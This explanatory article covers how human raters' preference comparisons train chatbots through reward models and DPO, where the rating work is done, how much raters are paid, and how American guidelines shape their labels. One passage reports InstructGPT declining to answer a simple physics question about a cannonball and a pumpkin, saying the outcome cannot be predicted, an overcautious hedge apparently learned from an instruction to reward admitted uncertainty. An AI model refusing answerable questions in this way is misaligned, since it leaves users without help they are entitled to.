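# Raters in the Global South and American guidelines: whose judgement trains English-language chatbots

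## How people's ratings train a chatbot

Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge what the chatbots write, then use those judgements to train them. A rater is a person who compares, scores, labels or rewrites text to train or test an AI model. The requester is the company that orders the ratings and decides which ones count as correct. Between them there is usually a vendor, which may be an outsourcing firm with offices or an online platform that hands out tasks. The rater follows a guideline, which contains instructions, categories and examples. Much of this work is done in the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, often called the Global South, while the orders come from richer countries. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, lists this as an ordinary feature of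 crowd work. For chatbots, the requester is most often American. A rater in Nairobi or Manila may therefore spend the day applying an American company's idea of a good English answer, and it is not obvious whose idea the finished chatbot learns.

### One comparison, from the screen to the model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the rating screens OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the example, the left of the screen shows an instruction to summarise a news article, and the right shows one summary written by a model. The rater scores the summary from 1 to 7, then answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrates a "protected class" (the American legal term for a group that discrimination law covers)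 or expresses a moral judgement. After scoring each summary separately, the rater ranks them all from best to worst on a second page. One of the example summaries reports that parrots mimic human speech, and another that they can understand numbers up to six.

A ranking like this is made up of preference comparisons, each recording only that a rater preferred one answer to a prompt over another. OpenAI showed its raters between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking covered between six and 36 pairs. OpenAI paid only one rater for most comparisons, to save money.

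These comparisons feed into post-training, which turns a model that has learned from a large body of text into an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the difference by giving two models the same opening words about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model without post-training names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. The post-trained model gives his name and the dates of both terms, then stops.

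OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, a team of about 40 raters wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to reproduce them on about 13,000 prompts. Second, the raters ranked model answers to some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer it had replaced with one that outputs a single number. That number is a score for an answer to a given prompt, and it should predict how much raters would like the answer. Third, the chatbot wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them in place of the raters, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot close to the version trained on the written examples.

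### The formula, and what it leaves out

To get from clicks to scores, the reward model needs some assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is still a common choice, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend on nothing but the gap between their scores:

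P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in a hundred. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same result as 2 and 1.

In training, the algorithm has only the raters' choices, so it looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. In the example above, it widens the gap between the scores a little when a rater picks A, and narrows it by about 2.7 times as much when a rater picks B, which was unlikely under the formula. The gap settles where the predicted share of wins matches the share in the data.

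In the formula, each answer's score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the rater. A real difference between groups of raters therefore affects the reward model in the same way as indecision. Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B, and seven choose A while three choose B. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.85, whether the seven and the three come from different countries and would make the same choice every time, or all ten are undecided and would each pick A seven times out of ten.

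Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. The rater's identity is one example, because requesters pool the data anonymously. They proved that training on such data ranks answers by a known voting rule, the Borda count, which scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. They give the example of an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of the students who rate it come from well-off families and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. These students prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less to everyone, including the students who need it.

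OpenAI checked whether its reward models had merely learned the habits of particular raters. It split the raters into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by the left-out group. This small drop is some evidence that the scores carry over from one rater to another. But OpenAI had screened all five groups in the same way and given them the same instructions, so the test doesn't show whether the models learned the raters' shared tastes or the rules they were all given.

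Some developers don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that a chatbot can learn directly from the comparisons. In their method, an answer's score is, apart from constants, the logarithm of how many times more likely the chatbot is to write it than at the start of this training. Training raises the probability of the answer the rater chose and lowers the probability of the one the rater rejected. This changes little about whose judgement shapes the chatbot, because the method puts its scores into the same Bradley-Terry formula.

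Post-training has grown considerably since InstructGPT. Developers now also reward models for answers that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics, and get many of their comparisons from AI feedback, in which a model does the rating. Human comparisons matter most where no answer key exists. Lambert says preference training mostly adds style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People from different places would probably differ on both.

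### The requester's rule or the rater's view

Raters seldom choose freely, because they follow a guideline that the requester and vendor agree on before the work begins. Lambert describes these guidelines as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities. What a rating means depends on the kind of guideline. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive guidelines, under which raters give their own view, from prescriptive ones, under which they apply the requester's rule whether or not they agree with it. Disagreement between raters under a descriptive guideline shows how their views differ, while under a prescriptive one it means that somebody has misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear.

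One experiment tested how much difference the guideline makes. Sixty raters, in three groups of 20, judged whether each of the same 200 Twitter posts was hateful. The first group gave their personal opinions and agreed with each other 73.9 percent of the time. The second group used a detailed guideline to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7 percent of the time. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition of hate speech, and agreed 72.5 percent of the time, no better than the group giving personal opinions. This suggests that a detailed guideline can keep most of a rater's own view out of the data, even if no rater changes their mind, but that asking raters to apply criteria with only a short definition does not.

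Guidelines for comparing chatbot answers tend to combine set instructions with the rater's own judgement. OpenAI told its raters how to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness against each other, and then to use their best judgement. It had them put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore prefer one answer under the first set of instructions and another under the second, without changing their opinion of either.

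Anthropic left more to its raters' judgement. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers assessed raters mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, not on whether they agreed about the choices. They did give raters a rule that "lying isn't helpful". Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a vendor's template, tells raters that the client wants to learn which responses people prefer, but then has them rank by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". It combines a descriptive aim, to record people's preferences, with a prescriptive instruction to apply a set rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that requesters who never settle which they want end up with data that neither capture opinion nor reflect one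 rule applied consistently.

### Three jobs that are easy to confuse

The people who "trained" a chatbot did at least three different jobs, though news coverage often describes them as if they all did the same work. A rater's taste or values can reach the model differently through each job.

One job is to label toxic text for a filter. The requester draws up categories, the rater assigns passages to them, and a separate program learns from these labels to spot similar text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's version, with categories for sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The best-known rating contract, the Kenyan one in TIME's *The $2 Per Hour Workers Who Made ChatGPT Safer*, was for this job. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Manual removal of harmful text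 to train AI models* (2023), the labels were to train a detector that would stop toxic output before users saw it and could help clean the training text of later models. This job can hardly teach a chatbot the rater's turns of phrase, but the rater's values can affect what the filter removes, since people disagree about what is hateful. The effect can be large for people whose language is removed. Ouyang and colleagues point to earlier work in which efforts to make models less toxic left them worse at handling text from under-represented groups.

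Raters who write model answers can pass on their own habits of language. The chatbot learns to reproduce their text word by word, including its vocabulary, spelling, politeness and order of argument, unless the guideline or an editor has removed these habits first. In OpenAI's procedure, the influence lasted into later training, which penalised the chatbot for drifting from the version that had learned from those answers. Lambert reports that stronger models now supply most example answers, though people still write some of the hardest.

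A rater comparing answers can only choose among the texts on offer, which usually all come from a model. But the choice can depend on tone, length, deference or moral outlook, and the reward model will learn whichever of these predicts raters' choices, whether or not the guideline mentions it. Optimising the chatbot against the reward model then carries these preferences into every conversation, and can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Companies still pay people for this work, although Lambert puts the cost of a single human comparison at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for one from a model. Lambert reports that leading developers treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

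### When rater and guideline differ

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of its raters, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, as well as their own, since they had written the instructions and answered the raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They did not measure how much came from each group. Lambert still lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow "the instructions or their innate values".

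A rater may find the more formal of two replies more courteous, while the guideline favours a casual tone. If she picks the formal reply and the requester keeps her answer, the model moves slightly towards her judgement. If she picks the casual one, the model moves towards the guideline, but her choice still appears in the data as a human preference.

A chatbot's behaviour can also follow neither the raters' judgement nor the guidelines. The layout of the task alone can change the raters' answers. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment with five designs of one labelling task, where the share of posts marked as offensive ranged from 52 to 59 percent. The reward model can also apply a rule more broadly than anyone intended. OpenAI told its raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. InstructGPT, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed,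 replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction contributed to this answer.

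## Where the rating work is done, and by whom

InstructGPT's raters lived mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia, which only partly matches the usual account of who trains chatbots. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* gives one version, in which demand for labelled data has spread the work to countries with cheaper labour, such as Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela. Many people in all four countries prepare data for AI companies, but most published figures combine work on chatbots with work that has no influence on their wording, such as outlining pedestrians in video for self-driving cars. To know whose judgement reaches a chatbot, we need evidence of people labelling, writing or comparing text, and there is much less of that evidence.

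### Kenya

Scale AI, an American vendor whose customers include OpenAI, looked for its first workers in Kenya and the Philippines. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) attributes the choice to both countries' history of outsourcing, excellent English and low wages. Scale AI reached Kenyans through Remotasks, its website for piecework done at home. Other vendors ran offices. The best known is Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Nairobi, Uganda and India.

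Kenya is best known in this field for the work Sama did for OpenAI. Perrigo's TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), found that OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers, split into three teams, labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama disputed parts of this, saying that take-home pay was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Workers told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, saying that OpenAI had begun asking it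 to collect images in illegal categories for a separate project.

All of this was labelling for a filter, so the contract is poor evidence for the common belief that Kenyans taught ChatGPT how to talk. Even for the filter, the workers weren't free to rely only on their own judgement. One worker was unsure whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence and asked OpenAI's researchers for a ruling. The documents Perrigo saw contain no reply.

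The case for Kenyan influence on chatbot answers rests more on Remotasks. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) describes the platform's training courses in Nairobi, which from 2019 took in 50 recruits every two weeks. Much of the work they learned didn't involve language, such as sorting clothes in mirror selfies or drawing boxes around motorcycles in laser scans. Kenyan workers told Dzieza that pay averaged $5 to $10 an hour when the platform arrived and had dropped to between $1 and $3 by early 2023. One of them, a student called Victor, had worked from a guideline nearly identical to one of OpenAI's, and Dzieza concluded that he had probably been training ChatGPT, for about $3 an hour. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a resemblance between two documents, and Dzieza doesn't say which kind of job it was. NTV Kenya's *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site*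 (2024) lists copywriting and "AI model training" among the tasks on offer, so Kenyans did at least some text work there.

Remotasks then left Kenya. Its email to users, quoted by Wanga (2024) in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, said the company was "discontinuing operations in your current location" from 8 March 2024 and gave no specific reason. Gold, summarising an investigation by the news site Rest of World, reports that Nigeria and Pakistan lost access in the same month. The Nigerian cut-off also offers a natural test of whether raters' own English affects how chatbots write. Okinyi (2024), who had worked for both Remotasks and Sama, writes in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* that thousands of accounts were closed across African countries.

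In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an AFP report of October 2025, Rojas found that Kenya's Data Labelers Association was considering legal action over wages that workers say Remotasks never paid. Scale AI acknowledged that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but said that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for every completed task. Its explanation for the closures is hard to reconcile with an email about location.

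The association, based in Nairobi, had about 800 members at the time. It was drafting a code of conduct for the platforms, which would include employment contracts, equitable pay, breaks and psychological support. Kenya had no law on this kind of work. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the association held one of its largest events at the Nairobi Arboretum in February 2026 to sign up new members. It was campaigning against strict confidentiality agreements and for better pay in a trade where many people earn a few dollars a day. Koebler found data labelling so common in the city that a driver taking him to an interview also did it.

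The Kenyan workforce of 2026 does many jobs that have little to do with rating chatbot answers. The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to label pornography frame by frame, and then held a second job impersonating AI companions in sexual chats with lonely people. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) follows a man who took what he thought was a call-centre job in Nairobi and found himself moderating social media posts. News coverage tends to call all these people "the workers who train AI".

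### The Philippines

The Philippines offered Scale AI the same advantages as Kenya on a larger scale, since it was already one of the world's main destinations for outsourced digital work. Tan and Cabato (2023) reported *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* for the Washington Post from Cagayan de Oro, a coastal city in the south, where young people worked from internet cafes, crowded offices and their homes. Former employees told the reporters that at least 10,000 Filipinos were on Remotasks.

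Pay was low and unpredictable. In *Behind the AI boom, the armies of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*, Rosano quotes a case from the investigation in which Remotasks paid a 23-year-old called Charisse 30 cents for four hours' work on a task that should have earned her $2. Workers also told the Post that the platform delayed or withheld payments without explanation.

Pharmacy Daily's summary of the same investigation mentions driving videos, images of politicians and celebrities, and chunks of text that workers edited to keep models like ChatGPT from producing gibberish. This editing is similar to writing model answers, but it doesn't show whether Filipinos also chose between answers.

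Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on that in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They released more than 40,000 preference comparisons commissioned by the chipmaker NVIDIA, along with a table of the countries where the raters lived. Scale AI supplied the raters for the English and coding tasks. Filipinos made up 3.2 percent of those who compared general English answers, so they were still doing this work after the project began in August 2024, a year after the Post's report. They made up a larger share of InstructGPT's far smaller team. Among the raters whose nationality OpenAI recorded, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American.

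### India

India had a huge outsourcing industry long before chatbots, and vendors built on it. Sama has staff there, and Privacy International's list of data-labelling companies includes iMerit and Karya, which both have Indian roots. Outlier, another Scale AI subsidiary, recruits Indians to work from home. It opened in 2023 specifically to supply people for chatbot training, whereas Remotasks had grown through work on images and laser scans.

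The only worker who explicitly describes the standard preference comparison is in India. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews, quotes an Outlier worker whose task was to "analyze, validate, and compare" two models' answers to a prompt. The worker spent about five hours a day on this for three days and earned $20 to $30, or about $1.30 to $2 an hour. Outlier then suspended the account for an alleged breach of policy and paid nothing. The worker doesn't say which language the answers were in.

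In HelpSteer3, Indians were only 2.8 percent of the raters for general English answers but 19.9 percent of those for coding answers, second only to Americans. NVIDIA required coding raters to have worked as software engineers. But culture has rather less influence on whether a rater thinks a function has enough comments than on which tone the rater prefers.

### Venezuela

Venezuelans entered the business for reasons that had little to do with language. Around 2017, German carmakers worried about Tesla and Uber started spending heavily on self-driving cars, and they needed people to mark every vehicle, tree and pedestrian in hours of video. Venezuela's economy was collapsing at the same time, leaving many educated people with internet connections but no usable salary. By mid-2018, according to MIT Technology Review, an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive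 Micro and Spare5, where they made up three quarters of the workforce.

Scale AI followed in 2019 and made the country a hub for its most laborious laser-scan projects. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro study Remotasks Plus, a scheme the company ran there from March 2020 to April 2021. It offered training and a minimum hourly wage for work such as tagging images and transcribing sound. Workers complained that it undercounted their hours. Scale AI cut bonuses in early 2021 and then closed the scheme, telling participants it had been an experiment.

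Oskarina Fuentes's career shows how different this work was from rating chatbots. Fuentes trained as an oil engineer and joined Appen, a vendor that serves companies such as Google, while still a student in Venezuela. She earned $10 to $15 a week at first. After moving to Colombia she averaged about $70 a week, until the supply of tasks shrank and she made $6 or $8 some weeks. She tagged images, sorted products into categories and sometimes moderated content, using Google Translate to read the English instructions. One type of product task came up so often that she no longer needed the translation. Someone in her position would have trouble judging which of two English paragraphs is more tactful, and MIT Technology Review doesn't report that she was asked to make such judgements.

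By October 2025 Fuentes was working for five platforms from Medellín, at 5 to 25 US cents a task. For *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 workers in Venezuela, Colombia, Chile and Mexico between May and August that year. Half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. Some named Remotasks and Appen, and some also named Outlier, whose main business is chatbot training. The sample is tiny and came from online groups, and Mushro is affiliated with a vendor, Sapien AI, but the survey suggests that some Latin American workers had begun to reach chatbot-training platforms. If they rate answers in Spanish, they may face the same difficulty as Kenyans do in English. Mushro reports that clients strongly prefer European Spanish, and that recordings made in Spain can pay more than three times as much as Latin American ones.

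### Counting the workforce

No reliable count of this workforce exists. Dzieza could find only a rough figure, "millions", in a Google Research paper, and it covers every kind of data labelling. Larger published figures also cover a broader group. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites the World Bank for between 150 and 430 million "data laborers", but AlgorithmWatch gives almost the same range, 154 to 435 million, as the World Bank's estimate for all online gig workers, including freelance translators and web designers. The informal government estimate of two million Filipino "crowdworkers", which appears in most retellings of the Post's investigation, doesn't count raters specifically either.

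Figures for single countries can't be added up or ranked either. The 200,000 Venezuelans had registered on two websites in 2018, and many may have done little or no work. The figure of 10,000 Filipinos is an estimate by former employees of one platform. The 800 Kenyans belong to a campaigning group. Registrations are especially likely to overstate the workforce, because a platform can sign people up at almost no cost. The Pulitzer Center carries a report that Mindrift, another vendor, celebrated having 10,000 members on its chat server, while one of them worried that there was "definitely not enough work" for so many.

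Cunyan Ma, an undergraduate, recently tried to map the whole industry. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) describes the map, which links 13 labelling companies to 141 corporate customers and to 31 countries with worker sites. The work is clearly more dispersed than the usual list of four countries implies. But Ma used the vendors' delivery centres as a stand-in for where people work. A country appears on the map whether its centre has 30 staff or 3,000, while people working from home for an online platform may not show up at all. Ma says the map isn't comprehensive. It doesn't show what share of the work any country does, or how much of that work involves chatbots.

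The list of leading countries depends on who compiles it. Mushro, relying partly on Sapien AI's own figures, names Venezuela, Colombia, Nigeria, Vietnam, India and the Philippines, but not Kenya.

HelpSteer3 gives clearer evidence, because the raters in its table were certainly comparing chatbot answers. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. The figures below show the percentage of raters in each part of the dataset who lived in each country.

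| Country | General English | Science and maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3 | 58.9 | 25.3 |
| United Kingdom | 16.9 | 17.0 | 3.4 |
| Canada | 10.8 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Philippines | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| India | 2.8 | 2.5 | 19.9 |
| Egypt | under 0.05 | none | 15.4 |
| Venezuela | none | none | 0.3 |
| Kenya | none | none | none |

Rich English-speaking countries, including Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, supplied 89 percent of the raters for general English answers. The four countries on Privacy International's list supplied 6 percent, all from India and the Philippines. Kenyans appear only among the raters for other languages, where they were 0.6 percent. But more than half the raters for coding lived in Africa, Latin America, or Asia outside its richest countries.

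This is only one dataset from one requester. Its percentages count people, not ratings, so a few busy raters could have done a large share of the work. NVIDIA started the project five months after Scale AI shut Kenyans out of Remotasks, and the same table compiled in 2022 might have looked different, as the nationalities of InstructGPT's raters suggest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't published anything comparable for their current chatbots. Still, the dataset is solid evidence about the job that matters most here, and it counts against the idea that English-language chatbots get their manners mainly from raters in Nairobi or Manila.

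Reports from the United States are similar. Dzieza interviewed a Texan, called Anna in the article, who answered a generic job advert that led her to Remotasks, the platform Victor used in Nairobi. She joined a chat room of 1,500 people who were training Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot, and talked to it all day for about $14 an hour plus bonuses. Google has also relied on GlobalLogic, a subcontractor whose American staff help train its Gemini chatbot. In September 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 of them, after several had complained about unequal pay and called for better conditions. One of them, Andrew Lauzon from Boston, had joined a union to campaign for sick leave and paid time off. Google told AFP that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions.

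Those dismissals show that insecurity isn't confined to poor countries, though the pay gap is still wide. In early 2023, Americans on Remotasks generally earned $10 to $25 an hour, while Kenyans earned $1 to $3. Scale AI said it set rates according to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living. But listed rates overstate what raters in rich countries earn for their time. A British PhD student told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier paid $15 an hour, just above the minimum wage, but a quarter of the time went on unpaid training, so the real rate was about $11. An American on the same platform put the real rate at under $5, counting all unpaid hours.

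### What hides a rater's country

Vendors and requesters keep most of this secret. A guideline or a batch of tasks can reveal what a company is building, and thousands of people see them, so vendors give projects code names like Pillbox Bratwurst and Cabbage Patch and make workers sign confidentiality agreements. When Dzieza was reporting, neither Scale AI's website nor that of Remotasks mentioned the other, and most of the Kenyans he met didn't know who ultimately employed them. OpenAI doesn't name its vendors, and Perrigo couldn't establish whether other vendors had worked alongside Sama. Outlier forbids workers even to discuss their guesses about who the client is. As a result, workers may have trained ChatGPT without knowing it, and those who say they trained it are usually inferring it.

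The trade in accounts can also make a country table wrong, even when the vendor publishes it in good faith. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how the trade works on Outlier, which pays by country, so an account registered in Canada earns far more than one registered in India. A resident of the richer country supplies the identity document and phone number. The worker connects through a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through a home connection in that country, and the two split the money.

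To see who would respond, the reporters posed as a Romanian called Tudor with work to hand out, offering 40 percent of an account's earnings. Six people, all from Kenya, offered to do the work. One, also called Victor, said he trained language models using English-language accounts, and showed the reporters a Canadian account he had used the week before. Its owner let him keep half the earnings. Another, in Nairobi, had been working on an Italian account. A third claimed to run a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. AlgorithmWatch suggests that so many of them were Kenyan because Remotasks had trained a large workforce there and then shut it out.

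These people's claims call for some caution, since they were advertising themselves and the market is full of swindlers. A dealer took $100 from the reporters for an account that never arrived. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and closes suspicious accounts, and workers in Europe had noticed it banning more people. But because of the remaining fraud, official figures probably overstate the number of raters in rich countries and understate the number in poor ones, since hardly anyone wants an account that pays Indian rates. An Indian offered the reporters his for $25, and there was little demand for it. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, also supplied HelpSteer3's English raters, so some of the raters listed as Canadian in the table above may well live in Nairobi. Still, fraud would have to be very common to turn the 89 percent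 into a minority.

### The move to specialists

The work has also been changing. As chatbots improved, a fluent reader with no special training could no longer tell which of two answers about organic chemistry was right, and requesters began paying for people who could. In 2023 Dzieza already found some specialist work at $50 an hour or more. By late 2025 Outlier was advertising for biologists, Malay speakers and people who could write code in Spanish, at $30 to $50 an hour. Anthropic told AFP that it requires its contractors to pay raters at least $16 an hour, more than five times the best rate Dzieza's Kenyan interviewees reported in 2023. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though they had the strongest models available to do the rating instead.

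AFP describes the sector as expanding in Europe and America, but specialist work also reaches the Global South. In HelpSteer3, the science raters, who needed a relevant degree, came from almost the same countries as the general English raters, while many of the coding raters came from Egypt, India, the Palestinian territories and Bangladesh. Much of the specialist work that reaches the Global South concerns code or local languages, where a rater has little say over what counts as good English.

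Access also depends on where a platform chooses to operate, whatever a person's qualifications. The Kenyans who answered Tudor's advert offered maths, physics, chemistry and biology, the skills Outlier says it wants, but they needed a foreigner's account to sell them. Nigerians were in much the same position. In May 2026, two years after Remotasks cut them off, Okeke (2026) reported in *Nigeria’s AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that the most valuable platforms still systematically excluded them.

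## What the guidelines assume, and why workers follow them

Requesters supply the guidelines, so raters in Caracas, Manila and Boston may all work from the same ones. Requesters rarely publish them, but workers pass them around and some end up online. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, collected 210 of them from three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires. The title borrows the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for a network of rules, habits and objects that determines what people take for granted. Miceli and Posada wanted to know whose view of the world the instructions contained, and why workers went along with it.

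They also conducted 55 interviews: 41 with workers, six with vendors' managers in Bulgaria, Iraq, Kenya and India, and eight with people at companies that order such work. They signed up to the three platforms, which they call Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub, and did some of the tasks. At the Argentine company, which they call Alamo, they sat in on briefings and client meetings. They found the Venezuelan workers through Facebook and Discord groups, and then through those workers' contacts. All the Venezuelan workers they interviewed therefore had links to groups where workers swap advice, so the study may overstate how common such advice is.

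The fieldwork ran from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of the tasks had nothing to do with chatbots. Workers outlined objects for self-driving cars, sorted pictures, checked search results and moderated posts. Two jobs were closer to chatbot work. In one, workers chose the better of two lists of search suggestions, which is effectively a preference comparison. In the other, they played a social media company's assistant and answered users from a prepared set of facts. Miceli and Posada can't tell us what any chatbot learned from these workers, but the working conditions they describe, with sudden suspensions and lost pay, closely resemble those that chatbot raters later reported on Outlier.

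### American categories in the labels

Most tasks involved sorting things into categories the requester had chosen, and some categories made the requester's country obvious. "Foreign language" meant any language other than English, even for workers who spoke Spanish. The examples of a "mail truck" were all US Postal Service vehicles. Yolima, who worked for Tasksource, made most of her mistakes on bathrooms, because the requester classified what she called a shower as something else. She also didn't know what Americans would call a *lavadero*, the laundry sink with a built-in washboard that is common in Latin American homes.

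Racial categories caused more serious trouble. In one facial-recognition task, workers had to label each face as White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian or Ambiguous. They could choose "Ambiguous" only if they couldn't identify the person's race. Many workers told the researchers that this kind of classification made no sense to them. The list includes "Latinx or Hispanic" as a race, although Latin Americans may be black, white, indigenous, Asian or of mixed ancestry. A worker in Caracas labelling a photograph of a black Venezuelan has to choose "African American", which he isn't, or "Latinx or Hispanic", which leaves out that he is black, and the data then records her choice as his race.

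Workerhub's requesters used a list from American law to define hate speech. A text counted as hateful if it contained discrimination, disparagement, negativity or violence against people because of a "protected attribute", or if it referred to hate groups. The United States has no general law against hate speech, but its discrimination laws protect people on grounds such as race and religion. They don't cover economic class, so a post expressing contempt for people who live in slums might not count as hateful. The American scheme also takes little account of societies with caste systems. Miceli and Posada think the requesters were mainly trying to reduce their legal risk, which is plausible but inferred from the wording of the instructions.

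A Clickrating task about search queries had a less obvious bias. Its instructions gave the example of "apple", which in the United States might mean the computer brand, the fruit or the music company. Workers had to keep only the "dominant" or common meanings of a query, unless they had a compelling reason to consider a minor one. A word's most common meaning may differ between Ohio and Venezuela, so a worker who relied on her own experience could get the answer wrong.

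American law can't explain some of the strangest rules. The researchers found a cartoon of figures wearing kippahs inside an oven, which they considered plainly antisemitic, but the requester had told workers not to count this kind of content as racist, even though US discrimination law protects Jews. Another rule has more to do with advertising than with nationality. A social media company had workers mark posts as "building awareness" only if they gave information about something like a brand or a product, which excluded posts mainly about the author's life.

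A requester that gave workers more freedom could still ask them to suppress their own way of speaking. One client let Alamo's staff invent their own labels for vehicles in a video, but wanted the labels in "neutral Spanish", without Argentine idioms. Workers and managers then argued about which words the client would consider neutral.

### Gonzalo's example

Gonzalo, a Workerhub worker, had trouble with a task labelling hateful posts on social media. The requester supplied many examples of what it did and didn't consider hateful, but the real posts were rarely as simple, so he had to interpret the context and decide for himself. If the requester disagreed with his decision, it marked his work as wrong. He said the requester wouldn't consider a sentence like "kick the latinos out" hateful, but a Latino would read it differently.

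Gonzalo honestly reads such a sentence as hateful, but labelling it that way lowers his accuracy score. He can protect his score by labelling it not hateful, but then the dataset contains a judgement he doesn't hold. Nobody who uses the data later can distinguish his answer from that of a worker who saw nothing wrong with the sentence. A model trained on the data learns the requester's reading, which a Venezuelan appears to share.

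The requester's reading is odd even by American standards. US discrimination law covers national origin, and one of Workerhub's definitions of hate speech included any negativity towards a group because of a protected attribute, so the sentence seems to qualify. Perhaps the requester saw it as an opinion about immigration, used a narrower definition for this task or made a mistake. It's impossible to tell, because Gonzalo was speaking from memory and Miceli and Posada don't reproduce the post or the official answer. Gonzalo faced much the same problem when he had to predict a stranger's judgement, and reading the rule more carefully might not have helped.

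### Why workers comply

On these platforms, an accurate answer was one that matched the client's. Dean, a machine-learning engineer at a German company that orders such work, told the researchers that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines", and that the guidelines come from what the client wants. Tasksource and Workerhub showed workers their accuracy score at the top of the screen, calculated automatically, partly by comparing their answers with ones already on file. Workers who disagreed with the requester on principle therefore lost accuracy just as inattentive workers did.

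Workers could lose their income for inaccuracy, and requesters put this threat in the instructions. One requester told workers "We value your individual opinion", then warned that "judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". This combines a descriptive request with a prescriptive penalty, and a sensible worker would give more weight to the penalty. All the platform workers in the study said they had often been shut out of tasks because an algorithm had rated their work as poor.

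A ban could also take money that workers had already earned. The platforms paid workers only once they had accumulated a minimum of $5 to $12, and anyone banned before then lost their earnings. Juan lost his Workerhub account even though his accuracy was high, and never found out why. He opened another with the same email address and worked for a week before the platform banned him again and kept the money. Rodolfo said Tasksource expelled people who had followed the instructions thoroughly. Such unpredictable bans give workers good reason to be more cautious than the rules require.

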